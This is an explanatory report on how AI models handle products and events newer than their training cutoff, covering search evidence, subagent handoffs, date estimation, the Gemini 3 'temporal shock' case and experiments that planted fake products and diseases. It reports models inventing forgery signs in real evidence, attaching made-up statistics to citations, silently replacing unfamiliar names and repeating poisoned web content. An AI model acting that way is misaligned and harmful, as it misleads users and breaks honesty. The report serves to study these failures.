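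Apple's list of phones that run iOS 27 would almost certainly include a plain iPhone 18 if Apple had released one by the time it wrote the list. With s at 0.99, the phone's absence from the list lowers the probability that it had been released from 72% to about 2.5%. The absence would not be evidence against a release the following spring. The minor speech model has little coverage, so s might be 0.6, and a search that finds nothing would lower its probability only from 78% to about 59%.

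How much weight a product's absence from search results deserves depends on the query. A search for "best iPhone camera 2025" had almost no chance of finding the iPhone 18 Pro, so the phone's absence from the results is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. A model should search for the product's exact name and check the maker's own product list before it concludes anything from finding no mention of it.

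### Existence, specifications and quality

Most pages about a product are right that it exists, even when they get other details wrong. The reseller AIML API, for instance, correctly reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash existed but gave a knowledge cutoff that was off by a year.

A page can easily be right that a product exists but wrong about its price or battery capacity, because existence is a yes-or-no question and those numbers have many possible values. The probabilities also multiply. If a product has a 98% chance of existing, and a page's price has an 80% chance of being right if it does, the price has about a 78% chance of being right. A maker's praise is almost no evidence of quality, since Apple would call its new camera the best yet whether or not reviewers agreed. The table gives rough judgements of what each kind of page can support.

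| Kind of page | That the product exists | Price and specifications | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's product page or documentation | Strong | Strong for the figures listed on that date | Weak |
| Test by a reviewer who had the product | Strong | Strong for what the reviewer measured | Strong, and better with several reviewers |
| Shop listing | Fairly strong if the shop has stock | Strong for that shop's price | None |
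| Reworded press release | Nothing beyond the maker's page | Nothing beyond the maker's page | None |
| Forecast or leak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Comparison page that names no sources | Weak | Weak | Weak |

If two sites give the same exact figure, they may both be right, or they may have copied it from each other or from a common source. Copying is more likely if the figure is unusual and the maker's page gives a different one.

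Measurements such as battery life call for several testers, because one reviewer's phone or method may be unusual. Shao and colleagues quote a standard result for estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size: k sources whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because they all run the same test program, are worth about 1.8. Even with endless reviewers of this kind the figure would never exceed 2, so one tester with a different method would add more than another ten with the same one.

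### Wording what remains uncertain

An answer should attach its doubt to the part that is doubtful. Once the maker's own page confirms a phone, a reminder that the phone came out after the model's cutoff tells the user nothing useful, and a general warning that "details may vary" hides which details the model has checked. A better reply might be:

> Apple lists the iPhone 18 Pro on its site. I found two reviews that praise the camera, but neither tested it against last year's model, so I can't say how much it has improved.

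When a model can't search, it should say that it doesn't know a product and explain why. It can reply that it doesn't know the product, that its training stopped in January 2025, and that the product may well have come out since. "May well" is a fair description of a 72% chance. If the model hasn't searched, "I can find no record of this product" is misleading, because most readers will think that it has.

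If a proper search doesn't find a product, the model can answer more firmly, provided it describes the search. For example, it could say that the maker's current list doesn't include the phone and that a search for the exact name found only predictions. When the model makes a claim about the newest product, it should give the date of the page it relied on. Probabilities to the nearest percent would be more precise than any of the inputs justify.

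### Reports from subagents

In many research systems, the lead agent that answers the user splits the task among subagents, which are other model instances that search, read pages and report back. Each subagent works in its own context window, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, so the lead agent usually sees the report but not the pages.

Subagents often run on the same model as the lead agent, or on a smaller one from the same developer. If their training text is the same, a subagent's failure to remember a product adds no evidence, because once the lead agent has failed, the subagent would fail too, whether or not the product is real. Counting both failures would cause only a small error for a model that has the date right, but for one that doesn't, the 7% would fall to 0.4% after a single subagent agreed that it had never heard of the product. Using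 models from different developers only partly solves this, because agents often share training data and fail together, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. A subagent with a later cutoff can help, since it may remember products that the lead agent could not.

A subagent's search findings deserve exactly as much weight as the pages behind them. The lead agent can judge those pages only if the report gives their addresses, their dates, and what each contains about the claim. The report should also list the searches that found nothing, because the lead agent can't estimate s without them.

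Two subagents that report the same thing may have read the same page. Anthropic describes this problem in its own research system, where a lead agent typically starts three to five subagents at once. Early briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage" were so vague that one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic now wants each brief to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. For a new product, the brief should probably also include today's date and the product's exact name. It should probably leave out the lead agent's own guess, because a subagent told to "confirm that there is no GPT-6" may look for reasons to agree.

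### How errors pass through a report

The best measurements come from systems that write long reports with citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 research questions. For each question, they compared up to ten sentences from each agent with the material the agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if that material didn't fully support it or its citations were missing or incomplete.

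| Share of sampled output with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 4% | 6% | – |
| Summaries of search results | 62% | 1% | 15% |
| Notes by research subagents | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Chapters by a reporter subagent | – | 62% | – |
| Lead agent's text | 31% | 17% | 93% |

AI-Q summarised all the results of a query at once, while the other two systems summarised one page at a time. That probably explains much of the difference in the second row, although the systems also used different models. In AI-Q, 79% of the mistakes in the subagents' notes were unsupported content rather than citation faults, so more than half of the sampled sentences contained something that the subagent's own material didn't fully support.

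The lead agents introduced 85% of the errors that reached the final reports in AI-Q, 53% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Most of those in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation faults. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout, repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. This would be especially harmful in an answer about a new phone, because the citation makes the invented figure look checked. Hirsch and colleagues also traced invented claims that appeared before reaching the lead agent. In one case, a search summary contained a fabrication, and the research subagent and the lead agent both repeated it unchanged.

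GPT-5 mini, an AI model, made these judgements. It matched people's verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but most of the differences in the table are too large for that to matter. A sentence judged "unsupported" may still be true. One flagged sentence drew on points that the cited page discussed but that the lead agent had never received, and the researchers suspect they came from the agent's memory. Such additions are often right on older subjects, but a model has nothing correct in memory to add about a product released after its training cutoff.

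Summaries can also omit details that would have made a careful reader suspicious. In Wang and Mannby's *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a lead agent that read a doubtful record itself noticed its missing provenance in all 180 trials, but a weaker subagent's summary mentioned the problem in only 96.

Agents that work later in a sequence don't seem to catch many earlier errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in turn, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier ones' mistakes. Familiar mistakes may be the hardest to catch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models more often adopt a wrong report when it matches an answer they already find plausible. For example, if a subagent searches with an outdated query and reports that the iPhone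 16 Pro is the newest model, a lead agent that remembers the same thing will probably accept the report without a second search.

### When the lead agent overrules a sound report

The opposite error is for the lead agent to reject a correct report because the product isn't in its training data. It may tell the user that the subagent made a mistake, or replace the new name with an older one without saying so. None of the studies above tested whether a lead agent rejects correct reports about new products, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* still lists how errors pass between agents as an open question.

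The closest evidence comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of the failed runs by one system, Magentic-One, 90% contained evidence against the wrong conclusion, but the agents never used it. The runs don't show why. The agents may have trusted their memory or lost track of a detail in a long run. Experiments on knowledge conflicts show that a single model sometimes trusts its memory over a page it has just read, and it would probably dismiss a secondhand report more easily.

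Measurements of errors between agents have their own problems. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that an automatic judge penalised agents for pointing out a teammate's mistake. Such a judge could also penalise a subagent for writing "the brief calls this phone a fake, but Apple sells it". *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that most evidence on unreliable agent reports relies on expert review or a single AI judge, with few checks of individual claims.

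### Checks that reduce both errors

Both errors become less likely when the lead agent sees the original text. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the subagents' notes in AI-Q with raw extracts from the cited pages. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding one sentence that told the lead agent not to use uncited information raised the first measure about as much and the second to 91.0%. The test had only 50 questions, so the gains in supported claims are not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. The reports' quality score hardly changed with either fix.

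Anthropic similarly suggests that subagents store structured results in files and pass back a reference, which avoids a "game of telephone" through the lead agent. Its research system also has a separate agent that reads the finished report and the documents to place the citations. This agent may catch an invented specification, but it runs too late to help if the lead agent has already dismissed a product and left it out.

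The lead agent can also ask the subagent a targeted question at the handoff, before other agents build on a doubtful fact, as *AgentAsk* (2025) recommends. "Which page gives that price, and what is its date?" is better than "Are you sure?", because the subagent has to go back to a page to answer it. A subagent's report that it has checked something is still only a claim. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that software agents had announced as complete, and 40% of the claims about code failed. Ten claims from one system can't establish a rate, but the lead agent can usually open the page behind a decisive figure in one extra step.

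### An example with GPT-6 Astra

Suppose in November 2026 a law firm asks a research assistant whether GPT-6 Astra can process a case file of 1.5 million tokens at once. The lead agent's training data ends in January 2025, and it has no knowledge of a model called GPT-6. It sends a subagent, which finds OpenAI's documentation and the PixelMind AI article from May, and reports that GPT-6 has a context window of about 2 million tokens, "confirmed by several sources".

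The lead agent can now go wrong in both directions. It may decide that the subagent invented GPT-6 and tell the firm about GPT-4o instead. Or it may pass on the 2 million and tell the firm that the file will fit. The report gives it no way to do better, since it contains neither an address nor a date. So the lead agent asks which page gives the figure, and the subagent goes back and replies:

> OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which I opened today, lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens. The figure of 2 million comes from a PixelMind AI article of May 2026, more than three months before OpenAI released the model. I have attached both links. I found no independent test of the context window.

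OpenAI's page settles whether the model exists. With the likelihood ratio of 100 used earlier, it raises the probability from 72% to over 99%, so the lead agent's failure to recall the model no longer matters. The May article can't have described a released product, so its figure for the context window deserves almost no weight against OpenAI's. Averaging the two figures would give about 1.5 million tokens and misleadingly suggest that the file just fits.

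The lead agent opens OpenAI's page to check the number, since the whole answer depends on it, and then writes:

> No. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra's context window as 1.05 million tokens, so you would have to split the file. I found no independent test of how well it handles documents near that limit, so it may be worth trying one part first.

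## When models reject true results as errors or fakes

The lead agent in that example accepted GPT-6 Astra once it opened OpenAI's page. Some models have instead called genuine material about recent events fake. In the best-known case, Google's Gemini 3 was wrong about the current year.

### The Gemini 3 episode

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. In his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model denied that it was 2025 and kept giving reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it accused him of making them with generative AI. It described "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and pointed to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs of forgery.

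Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With the tool on, Gemini 3 searched the web and corrected itself, writing "My internal clock was wrong," according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. It also apologised and confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes the same sequence, but both articles rely on Karpathy's posts, so they count as one source.

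Gemini 3's mistake is partly excusable because all the evidence it rejected came from the user. Anyone can write a fake article or generate a picture, and without search the model couldn't verify them. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. He doesn't describe the prompt, but if it gave an earlier date, the model was following its developer over a user, as developers normally want.

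This excuse works for doubts about a particular article, but much less well for doubts about the year. Very few people would forge news stories, encyclopedia entries and thumbnails to convince a chatbot that it is 2025, whereas everyone who uses a newly released model is using it after its training cutoff. The "dead giveaways" the model claimed to find are even harder to excuse. The entries were real, so it had either invented the flaws or misread harmless details. It could have replied that it could not check the articles, and that November 2025 was a likely date for a model whose training text ended that January.

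Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to guess rather than decline to answer may have contributed. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model with this tendency would be more likely to call an article fake than to express uncertainty.

### Working out today's date

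A language model can get the current date from its system prompt, a tool or the user. Otherwise, it has to guess the date from its training.

Many open models come with a chat template, which is code that formats a conversation before the model reads it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that these templates often print the date at the top of the system prompt, and nearly all take it from the computer's clock. Llama 3.1's template doesn't read the clock, so its date becomes outdated unless the developer supplies a new one.

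The same model can get the date right in one place and wrong in another. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread that began on Google's developer forum in April 2025, one user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the Gemini app but a date in May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user explained that models in the app have tools that can find the date, while those in AI Studio have no tools unless the developer enables them.

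When a model has to guess the current year, its answer tends to be close to its training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measured the guess in two ways, by asking for the year and by looking at verb tenses. Given "In 1960 there", a model usually continues with "was", while for a year far in the future "is" or "will" is more likely. The first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones counts as the model's present. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year was on average about 10 months from the training cutoff.

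The year a model gives when asked depends more on later training. Small OLMo 2 models gave inconsistent answers until their developer trained them on example conversations. They then answered 2023, the most common year in those examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, the model trained on them answered 2223.

These habits give a poor estimate of the date, because people mostly use a model long after its cutoff. If use is spread evenly over a model's time in service, the average conversation takes place at:

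cutoff + gap before release + ½ × time in service

Gemini 2.5 Pro was released about 4½ months after its training cutoff and was scheduled to stay in service for about 17½ months. If use were even over that period, its average conversation would fall about 13 months after the cutoff, in early March 2026. Use is never perfectly even, and a model's training data can't include its retirement date, though it can show how long earlier models lasted. With no other information, about a year after the cutoff is a much better guess for the current date than the cutoff itself.

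Even this rule fails if the model uses the wrong cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its cutoff as September 2022, while Anthropic gave it as April 2024. Adding 13 months to the model's date gives October 2023, six months before its training data ended.

Stating the date in the system prompt solves only part of the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* gave models 351 different years this way and checked whether each measure moved to the given year.

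| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Year implied by verb tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, trained with a year in its system prompt | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Qwen3.5 9B repeated the given year every time, but its verb tenses almost never matched that year. The years ranged from 1900 to 2250, so most were far from the present, and a shift of a year or two might be easier. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from judging whether a phone exists. Still, the result shows that a model can give the right date when asked and still write as if the date were earlier.

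### How a wrong date makes evidence look forged

In the Gemini 2.5 thread, a user was fixing a script with the model on 3 April 2025 and noticed a remark in its reasoning that the file dates were "far in the future" and probably came from a faulty clock. When the user told it the date, the model compared this in its reasoning with an "internal clock" that it didn't have. It then listed possible explanations: a typo, which it judged the most likely, a sincere mistake, a test of its knowledge, or a computer set to the wrong year. It replied that it was 3 April 2024, apparently taking the day and month from the user and keeping its own year.

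The list left out the possibility that the user was right. Once a model treats its assumed date as certain, it has to explain every newer date as an error or a deception. It can dismiss a single timestamp as a typo, but not an article that describes events from 2025 in detail. Forgery is then the most likely remaining explanation, and further articles only make the forgery look more elaborate. This is why showing Gemini 3 more material didn't help Karpathy, just as two independent pages couldn't make up for a wrong date in the earlier calculation.

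Another user in the thread shared a picture from a security camera, and Gemini told them that the year on it was wrong. The user played along and eventually got Gemini to accept that they were sending it information from the future, but it still treated April 2024 as the present.

The mistake can waste people's time. One contributor said that when they asked an AI for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts, it insisted that a wrong date on the network was causing the problem. Someone who doesn't realise that the model has assumed the wrong year may look for a clock fault that doesn't exist.

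### Doubting its own search results

A model with search and the correct date may still treat true results as fake, although Karpathy's case could suggest otherwise. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, describes Gemini 3.0 Pro answering questions with search turned on and the current date in its prompt. The model's final answers were nearly always reasonable, but its visible reasoning often treated the search results as fiction.

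When asked who led the US Department of War, for example, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had noted that the news reports were from 2026 and suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were at the frontier, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, although both were on sale and the person who wrote the post was using GPT-5.2 at work. For another question, it treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that someone was testing it.

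Neither excuse from Karpathy's case applies here, because the model found the pages through its own search and the prompt gave the right date. But the harm was much smaller. The model spent extra time and text building a hypothetical scenario, then answered as if it were real. This is better than telling users that their evidence is fake, but it is probably unreliable, because a model that treats GPT-5.2 as imaginary may leave it out of a comparison or warn that it is only a rumour.

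These examples come from one person and don't show how often this happens. A model's visible reasoning also doesn't always reveal what determined its answer. Here, the model's stated doubts had little effect on its answers.

### Possible causes of the doubt

The simplest explanation is that developers train models to resist false assumptions in questions, such as the assumption that France has a king, and the models then resist true ones too. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested training against prompt injection as a related cause. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that reads it. The hidden text often includes strange claims about the model's situation, so a model that has learned to distrust such claims might also distrust surprising news.

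There is some indirect evidence that making models more suspicious can lead them to doubt true claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the believability of true and false claims about recent events from 1 to 7. Among claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported having no factual knowledge of, a briefing on common persuasion tricks lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its rating of false ones. Adding a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false reversed the drop.

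The briefing was part of the prompt rather than training, and the model was role-playing various US adults. The briefing also helped GPT-4o-mini, even without the reminder. Instructions that encourage suspicion can make a model doubt true news, but the effect depends on the model and the wording.

Other evidence counts against this explanation for Gemini. *When Models Know Better* describes giving Gemini three false premises in academic language, including a circle with four corners. The model accepted all three and invented equations to support them, though it could identify the errors when asked directly. Three prompts are weak evidence, but a model with a strong general resistance to false premises should have objected to a circle with corners. Gemini may treat an academic exercise differently from a claim about the date, or it may not have this resistance.

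Training in artificial settings is another possible cause. Developers often train agents on tasks in made-up companies, with invented emails, websites and dates. A model that has seen many such tasks could learn that an unexpected date usually means the task is an exercise. Gemini 3.0 Pro described its search results as "simulated" in its reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show where the habit came from.

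Some training rewards a model for rejecting later information. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses criticism of a model's answers to teach it to reason as of an earlier date. Under its instructions, a claim is wrong if it depends on information from after that date. The model may describe an event as planned if people knew of the plan by then, but not as completed. This is useful for testing forecasts, where the model must not use hindsight. If the training carried over to ordinary conversations, though, a model would call a phone "expected" when it had been on sale for a year. There is no sign that Google trained Gemini this way.

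A third possibility is that the model suspects a test. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at recognising evaluations, and tests often do contain invented documents. Both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro mentioned a test in their reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 considered a test only after noticing that the dates disagreed, so its suspicion looks more like a result of the wrong date than a cause of it. The order is less clear for Gemini 3.0 Pro. An experiment could vary how well the prompt establishes the date and count how often the model mentions testing, but nobody seems to have published one.

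A large gap between a model's training cutoff and the date in its prompt might also cause doubt by itself. Zahran and colleagues in effect tested this by changing only the date in prompts to six open models. They used questions on general knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions, whose answers don't depend on the date. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly reduced any model's accuracy. But when they searched all possible years for harmful dates, they found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's general knowledge score by 36.5 points.

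The Llama models lost accuracy mostly by refusing to answer, and often mentioned the gap between the date and their cutoff of December 2023. The size of the gap didn't explain the refusals on its own. With the day fixed at 14 July, Llama 3.1 8B lost no more than 5.2 points on the general knowledge or maths questions for any year from 1 to 9999. A gap of one or two years was therefore not enough to make these models refuse ordinary questions. The test didn't include recent web pages, so it doesn't show whether the same gap would make them doubt a new product.

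Of these explanations, the most directly supported is that the model assumes the current date is near its training cutoff. This assumption appears in the model's output in both the Karpathy case and the forum thread. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.0 Pro had the right date and still treated it as hypothetical.

### When memory competes with the page

A model may also keep giving an old answer because it learned that answer too well. Researchers study this through knowledge conflicts, in which a passage given to the model contradicts what it learned in training. They ask the model a question and check whether its answer matches the passage or its training.

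In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs, such as the heads of companies, footballers' clubs and warnings on drug labels. Every prompt gave the current date. In August 2026, for example, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March, but the model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

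Errors like this were uncommon overall. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same search results, which always included a page with the right answer. On simple questions, the models were right 86% to 95% of the time. Across all types of prompt, they gave the outdated answer in 6.4% of cases where they opened no page, compared with 1.3% where they opened one and cited it.

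This suggests that models give many outdated answers because they haven't read the evidence, rather than because they reject it. A further test with claims about footballers' former clubs supports this. The researchers compared how often three models accepted the old club when they had to find the right page themselves and when the page was already in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted the old club, page among search results | Accepted the old club, page in the prompt |
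|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma didn't open a page in any of its 14 failures. Qwen, the smallest of the three models, still accepted the old club in 8 of 49 cases with the correct page in its context, so missing evidence can't explain those errors.

Walters and colleagues estimated which answer was ahead at each layer of the models. In Qwen's failures, the new club at first ranked above the old one in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the output. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in Gemma the old club led throughout. The page had influenced all three models, but not enough to change their answers.

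The prompt in this test gave the old club an extra advantage by including a list of facts that named it as the current club, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The test resembles a conversation in which the user has already stated the outdated answer, or a brief in which a lead agent has included its own wrong guess. The researchers also observed the layers without changing them, so they can't conclude that the late reversal caused the errors.

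Models may accept outdated documents more often than they reject correct ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. They could already answer many of these questions, so following the document often didn't require them to change their answer. But a single outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's, even when the prompt didn't tell the models to trust it. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

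Dates did little to help the models judge these documents. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues varied only the date of the question, so that the old document's advice was valid on one date and outdated on the other. The models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. The larger models could apply a stated rule about validity, but they rarely inferred one from two dates. Similarly, a model given today's date and its own cutoff may fail to conclude that a new product has had time to appear.

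### Confidence and implausible evidence

Ahmed and colleagues cite Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) among earlier work showing that incorrect text could override a model's correct answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that a model resists a passage that contradicts it more when it is certain of its own answer. Certainty here depends on how often the fact appeared in the training text and how consistently the text stated it. The paper uses Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency, and a low number of edits to the fact in Wikidata as a measure of consistency.

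By this account, a model should resist correction about the newest iPhone because its training text mentions iPhones very often, but it should also be easier to persuade because that text names a different newest iPhone for each year. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* finds that frequency matters more for facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports instead that a fact's tendency to change is the most consistent sign that a passage will fail to persuade a model, and a better one than the fact's popularity. The papers give different reasons, but both results suggest that models may keep some of the answers that most need updating.

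*Task Matters* (2025) found that models also relied on their memory over a supplied passage more often as the passage became less plausible. On tasks that required using the text, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the text implausibly contradicted its memory than when there was no contradiction. Relying on memory is sensible if the passage is false, but the plausibility of a true report about a new product depends on the date the model assumes. For example, an ordinary article about the iPhone 18 Pro from October 2026 would seem bizarre to a model that assumes it is still early 2025.

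Nearly all these experiments use questions that already had an answer, which the researchers altered or later events changed. A question about the newest iPhone is similar, because an old answer competes with the new one. A question about whether the iPhone Duo exists is different, because the model has no earlier answer, only an unfamiliar name. The high rates at which models followed current documents are encouraging, but they don't necessarily apply to new products.

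### New names treated as mistakes

Most false rejections are probably milder than the one Karpathy met, and more like ChatGPT's reply to Mat Gallagher that the iPhone 16 was still "expected". A contributor to the Gemini 2.5 thread complained that Google's models of the time tended to treat anything newer than their training data as a typo.

In software, a model can act on this assumption without mentioning it. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant with a cutoff of January 2025 to fix a login fault. The program is set to use Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the assistant doesn't recognise, so it replaces the name with Gemini 2.0 Flash while making the other changes. If Google has retired the older model, the program stops working and the developer can trace the error. Otherwise, the program keeps running with worse results, and the developer may not notice for weeks. The same can happen with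 a software library's version number.

This example is hypothetical, and no study seems to have counted such corrections. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on four subjects, including software, and found that they almost always followed current documents. A coding assistant with the library's latest documentation would therefore probably leave a valid new version number alone. The greater risk is that the assistant will mistake a name for an obvious typo and change it in passing, without looking it up.

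## When models accept products that do not exist

A model could avoid most false rejections by accepting whatever a search finds about anything newer than its training text. But it would then also accept products that don't exist, because people can publish pages about those too. Journalists and researchers have planted such pages to test chatbots, and many of the chatbots repeated the invented claims.

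### Why a new name is easy to fake

A model can detect a false claim about an old product when the claim contradicts its training data. For example, a page that says the iPhone 15 Pro has a nine-inch screen contradicts many descriptions in that data. But the training data contains nothing about a wristband that someone made up last week, so the model can't check a page about it in the same way.

Search normally offers a second check, because it also finds what other people have written. This check is weak for a new name too, because a search returns mostly pages that contain the name, and only the fake product's promoters use it until somebody exposes the fake. A real product can look much the same in its first days, when a search may find only the maker's announcement and copies of it.

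Qing Xiao, a doctoral student who studies AI at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) that a model can check some claims against reliable databases but is easy to manipulate on niche topics where it has very little data.

### A contest, a wristband and an illness

A single web page can be enough to get a model to repeat a false claim. BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google search data for the topic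 was a flat line, so his page had almost no competition.

Germain is a real person with a false achievement, but he also invented several traffic officers supposedly famous for hula-hooping. The officers are closer to a fake product. Google had told Germain that it was already working on the problem, but when Pierre-Louis searched for the officers during their interview, Google's AI summary presented two of them as real.

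A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival hot dog ranking with herself in first place, but the system she was trying to fool still named Germain. He suspects that his claim had more support by then because it had been repeated in several blogs and in his own BBC article, which called it false. If he is right, an article that corrects a false claim can sometimes make a system more likely to repeat it.

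The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV ran a similar test with an invented product for a consumer rights programme broadcast on 15 March 2026. It had promotional articles published about the "Apollo-9", a smart wristband that supposedly measured blood sugar and had quantum-entanglement sensors. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours of just over a dozen articles being uploaded. China Media Project (2026) adds that several platforms were recommending it three days later. The two accounts differ on whether CCTV's reporters or an industry insider working for them created the product, and neither names the models.

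ByteDance said the method did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said the method did not affect the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model, which leaves open whether Qwen's searches could find the fake articles.

The Apollo-9 wristband had absurd specifications, including "black hole-level battery life". An implausible specification is one of the few warning signs available to a model when a product's name is new to it. The models that recommended the wristband evidently did not account for this one.

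A day after the programme, some users still received recommendations for the Apollo-9, but The Star reports that most chatbots had since begun to describe it as fictitious. The companies may have intervened, or the chatbots may have found the news coverage. The correction was unusually public, and a fake product that no broadcaster exposes could stay in chatbots' recommendations for much longer.

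In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania, which lasted longer than the wristband. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that the team put two fake studies on a server for unreviewed papers and that both have since disappeared. The team also mentioned the condition in a few blogs.

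The studies were full of warnings. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the text said the entire paper was made up, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots suggested the illness anyway. When she described red eyelids, they first went through conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the systems that repeated the false information.

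In this case the user didn't have to know the invented name, because the chatbot supplied it. A question such as "Which wristband measures blood sugar?" could lead a chatbot to name a fake product in the same way.

Other researchers then cited one of the studies in a peer-reviewed journal and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave the fake condition what looked like independent support. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots treat bixonimania as more credible.

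She attributes the result mainly to the text that companies collect for training. But she also says the systems picked up the blogs immediately, which suggests live search, since a new model takes months to train and release. If invented claims do enter a later model's training text, the model may learn them, and what it learned will then seem to confirm the planted pages.

### An invented brand with an official website

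A test by Ahrefs compared more systems. Ahrefs sells search marketing tools, including one that tracks what AI systems write about a brand, so it has a commercial interest in showing that brands need to worry. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) describes inventing Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and building its website in about an hour. He asked eight AI products 56 questions about the brand.

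He then added a page to the site denying various claims about the company, and planted three articles elsewhere that contradicted the site and each other. One was a fake investigation of the brand. Finally, he asked the 56 questions again.

| System | With only the brand's own site | After the planted articles |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | 53 or 54 of 56 answers acceptable | Repeated planted claims in under 7% of answers |
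| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often declined to treat the brand as real | Repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of answers |
| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of the questions | Repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Denied that the brand existed | Denied that the brand existed |

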